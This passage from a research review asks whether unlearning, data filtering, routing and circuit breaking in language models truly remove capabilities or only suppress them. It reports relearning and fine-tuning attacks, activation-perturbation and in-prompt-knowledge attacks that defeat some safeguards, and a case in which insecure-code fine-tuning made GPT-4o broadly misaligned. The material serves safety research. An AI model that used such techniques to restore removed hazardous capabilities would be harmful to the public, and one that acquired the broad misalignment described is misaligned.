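In the tiny autoencoders that Samanta and colleagues trained with a fixed encoder, restoring a single bias brought back much of the suppressed feature B. The detection score (AUROC) for B rose from 0.505 to 0.815, compared with about 0.85 in similar models before suppression. AUROC is the probability that B's output is higher for a random input containing B than for a random input without it. Ties count as half, so an output stuck at zero scores 0.5.

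The repair works because of the last step of the network, which computes B's output as

y = max(0, s + b)

where s is a score calculated from the hidden values and b is the bias. Suppose s is 0.6 for an input with B and 0.1 for an input without it. If training pushes b down to −1, both outputs are zero and nobody can tell the inputs apart. With b back at −0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0. The score s carried the information all along.

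A larger output does not prove that the ability is back. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the suppressed score with its absolute value. This made B's output much larger, but the AUROC fell to 0.159 because the output was usually higher for inputs without B. Even the successful repair only partly restored the ability, detecting 35.5% of the inputs that contained B when the threshold was set to give about 1% false alarms.

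When the encoder could change too, the same repair left the AUROC at 0.501. In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues started with suppressed models and trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output at all. The size of B's contribution to the hidden values still fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B was unrelated to the other features, so its contribution only interfered with their reconstruction. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this interference adds

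(σ² / n) · vᵀHv

to the loss, where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, v is B's contribution to the hidden values and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to it. Training can lower this term by shrinking v.

These experiments test suppression after learning, not prevention, because every model had already learned to report B. A network that never learned B has no earlier bias to restore. The repair also required a saved copy of the old value, which someone who downloads a finished model would not normally have.

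### What relearning speed can show

Fine-tuning can undo a small change to a network without a saved copy of the original. If the network still performs a function and something later in the network blocks the result, gradient descent only has to remove the block, which may take very few examples, whereas an absent function has to be learned from the data. The number of examples needed therefore helps distinguish a blocked capability from an absent one.

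Even if knowledge of a topic returns quickly during fine-tuning, the result is ambiguous unless researchers compare the model with one of the same size that never trained on that topic. A model that knows chemistry and medicine will learn biology quickly, whether or not it has any hidden biology knowledge.

A slow return can also be misleading, because a badly damaged model learns everything slowly and an attacker may find better data or a better learning rate than the researchers did. O'Brien and colleagues point out that fine-tuning attacks give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

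### The price of relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues ran this comparison on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned all the parameters on equal amounts of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens, and the original corpus contained roughly 137 million (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The last column gives the relearning data as a share of those 137 million tokens.

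| Treatment | Steps to match the ordinary model | Biology tokens used | Share of the biology in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Narrow filter (biology) | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Broad filter (biology and neighbouring subjects) | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

RMU scrambles a finished model's activations on the forget set. In this model, it changed only the MLP weights in three of the 16 layers, over 250 short steps. The other 13 layers kept whatever they had learned about biology, which may be why so little fine-tuning was enough to reverse RMU's effect.

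The model treated with Selective Gradient Masking needed seven times as much biology text to relearn biology during fine-tuning as the RMU model, and about as much as models trained without the biology articles. This is good evidence that deletion removed most of the knowledge rather than suppressing it.

Fine-tuning required a lot of data but little computation. It took 350 steps, less than 4% of the 9,689 in the original training run, because most of the original run covered other subjects. Biology text is also free. The result would be more reassuring for a subject on which an attacker could not easily collect 92 million tokens.

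Masking had also left the model slightly worse at general knowledge, so it might have relearned biology slowly because it learned everything slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues took earlier checkpoints of the two filtered models, at 8,500 steps for the narrow filter and 8,000 for the broad one. These checkpoints had about the same general loss as the masked model, or slightly higher. The researchers fine-tuned them in the same way.

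The masked and narrowly filtered models took about the same number of steps to reach the target. General damage therefore does not explain the masked model's resistance, although it could explain its 25-step lead over the narrowly filtered model in the main test. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first than the narrowly filtered model's, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues infer that masking removed some of the biology only superficially, but most of it still took a long time to relearn.

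### Weaker results from the first routing method

The original routing experiments were less favourable to routing. Cloud and colleagues retrained their 28-million-parameter story models on 64 stories about trees and recorded the lowest loss that each model reached on other tree stories. When every tree story had a label, the model trained on filtered data was the most robust to retraining. RMU had raised the loss most beforehand, but retraining undid most of that increase.

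Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA), the group's first routing method, kept the loss on tree stories higher than RMU did. However, ERA also made the model worse at stories in general, which raises the loss on tree stories too. Once the researchers corrected for this, ERA was only as robust as RMU. Applying RMU to a model treated with ERA worked better than either method alone. When some labels were missing, ERA resisted retraining better than all the other methods, including filtering.

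With complete labels, routing did no better than ordinary unlearning in one study, while in the other, routed models needed seven times as much data to relearn. Selective Gradient Masking blocks updates from labelled forget data more strictly than ERA does and covers every layer, which may account for part of the difference. The tests also measured different things, since Cloud and colleagues gave every model the same 64 stories, while Shilov and colleagues kept training until each model had caught up.

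Cloud and colleagues' relearning test on their 700-million-parameter virology model was even smaller, with 20 training steps on two documents. The deletion had raised the loss on hazardous biology, and the loss on general text even more. By the end of the test, the loss on general text had almost fully recovered, and the loss on hazardous biology had fallen far below its peak, to only 0.18 above its original level. Much of the initial rise was therefore probably general damage, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model relearned most of the hazardous material. The remaining gap suggests that the model had lost some specific knowledge. Two documents are too few to show how long that effect would last, and the test had no filtered or RMU-treated model for comparison.

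### GRAM and MaxEnt

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM's removable modules with an unlearning method called MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the forbidden topic. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of each possible next token w. Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. A second term in the loss preserves the model's predictions on other text. Nothing in this objective requires the model to lose what it knows about the topic, as long as its predictions stop showing it.

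The researchers fine-tuned each of their 26-million-parameter story models for 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 means that a model predicts text as well as the ordinary baseline. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of the gap to the baseline that fine-tuning closed.

| Method | Removed topics, before fine-tuning | Removed topics, after fine-tuning | Share of the gap closed | Core topics |
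|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% | 0.94 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% | 0.96 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.84 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% | 0.96 |
| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 | 6% | 0.25 |

After fine-tuning, GRAM recovered about as much as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost nearly all of its effect. DEMix, which has separate experts but no shared core, appears to resist relearning best, but it had hardly learned to predict any kind of story. The LoRA models were also worse at the core topics, so their lower scores may not mean they removed the topics more precisely.

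The 800-million-parameter models gave a similar result in a harder test. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed domain, such as virology. They allowed up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the best checkpoint. In their July 2026 summary, they report that the MaxEnt model recovered to near the baseline, while the filtering, LoRA and GRAM models resisted recovery well.

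Removal also seemed to become more robust as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But the relearning sample stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew about a hundredfold. The sample was equivalent to about 22% of the original training text on each domain for the smallest model, and about 0.2% for the largest. Larger models therefore faced a much weaker test relative to what they had lost, so the trend is weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker. Roland and colleagues describe the relearning budget as a model of a limited adversary, and expect larger budgets to restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

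The resistance to fine-tuning also depends on deleting the module. When the researchers gradually raised one module's contribution from zero to full strength, its capability returned to the baseline level without any fine-tuning. A company can safely leave an unused module in the file if it keeps the weights private, but it has to delete the module before publishing them.

### Three hundred million tokens of biology papers

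The longest of these attacks targeted filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 documents related to biological threats for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the parameters and twice using LoRA.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, and with a version of circuit breaking that adds adversarial training. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning attack for the full 10,000 steps. They estimated that this was more than ten times the resistance of the methods applied after training. Glarou and Jaggi found a gap of similar size in their 1.03-billion-parameter medical models, though they suppressed the knowledge throughout pretraining as well as filtering it.

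In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a harmless collection of Wikipedia articles. This test separates silenced knowledge from absent knowledge more clearly, because the models could learn little or nothing about biological threats from it, so any knowledge that returned must mostly have been there already. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

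Ordinary training had the opposite effect on Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder, where learning the other features gradually erased the suppressed feature, B, which was unrelated to everything else the model had to reconstruct. Biological knowledge helps a language model predict many kinds of text, so further training is less likely to erase it and may repair the activations that circuit breaking disrupted.

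O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models without changing their weights, by adding optimised disturbances to the activations at five layers. These disturbances were surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to score each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, better test-taking could also explain some of the apparent recovery in any multiple-choice relearning test.

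The researchers tried to strengthen filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the last phase of pretraining. They used a language model to rewrite the relevant papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious. The models seemed slightly slower to relearn the subject, but training on the false documents often raised their scores on hazardous biology. The researchers think the documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

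Running 10,000 steps is not much for an attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the main obstacle. The documents they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Collecting hazardous material would probably require more expertise, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

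The result also may not carry over to much more capable models. Even the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions, so there was not much knowledge to recover. A frontier model might learn more from each document and need fewer of them.

### Knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use facts filtered out of their training data when the prompt supplied them. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with Selective Gradient Masking, though they did not test it. This limit should apply to any method that removes knowledge but leaves the model able to read technical text.

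Adding circuit breaking kept the filtered models from using such facts, but the combination failed when attackers both fine-tuned the model and gave it a paper's abstract containing the answer. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this combined attack. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, while the abstract supplied the information the filter had removed.

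How much this matters depends on where the missing information is. O'Brien and colleagues note that if it is easy to find with a search engine, a person could look it up and the model would add little. The model could add more if the user has the right papers but cannot understand or combine them. In that case, removing facts from the weights offers little protection unless it also makes the model worse at the surrounding science, which filtering and routing are usually designed to avoid.

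### Dispositions after later fine-tuning

All these relearning tests measure knowledge. Evidence on dispositions is much scarcer and less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues attacked another group's models, which had fewer than 2 billion parameters and were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the bad behaviour.

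A model may need much less new information to acquire a disposition than to learn a subject such as virology. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, though it had been well behaved before. A model in which training had successfully prevented misalignment could presumably learn it just as easily from a new dataset, so even completely preventing a disposition from forming may give little protection against later fine-tuning.

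The way the preventive methods work also suggests that their protection may not survive later fine-tuning. BLOCK-EM's penalty applies only during the training run, so at best the resulting model is as resistant to the next harmful dataset as the original was. Preventative steering might leave some resistance, because a strong vector can push the weights away from the trait, but later training could reverse that shift. A developer who controls every round of fine-tuning can apply the protection each time, but can't make other people use it once the weights are public.

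Harmless fine-tuning would be a fairer test of these methods. A developer could fine-tune three models on ordinary data: one trained with BLOCK-EM, one trained on the same bad advice without protection, and the original model. The developer would then test them repeatedly on unrelated prompts. If misalignment returned only in the protected model, the penalty had probably hidden part of it. A second round of fine-tuning on new bad advice, without the penalty, would show whether the protected model became misaligned sooner than the original. This comparison needs the original model to show how quickly misalignment develops in a model that never had it.
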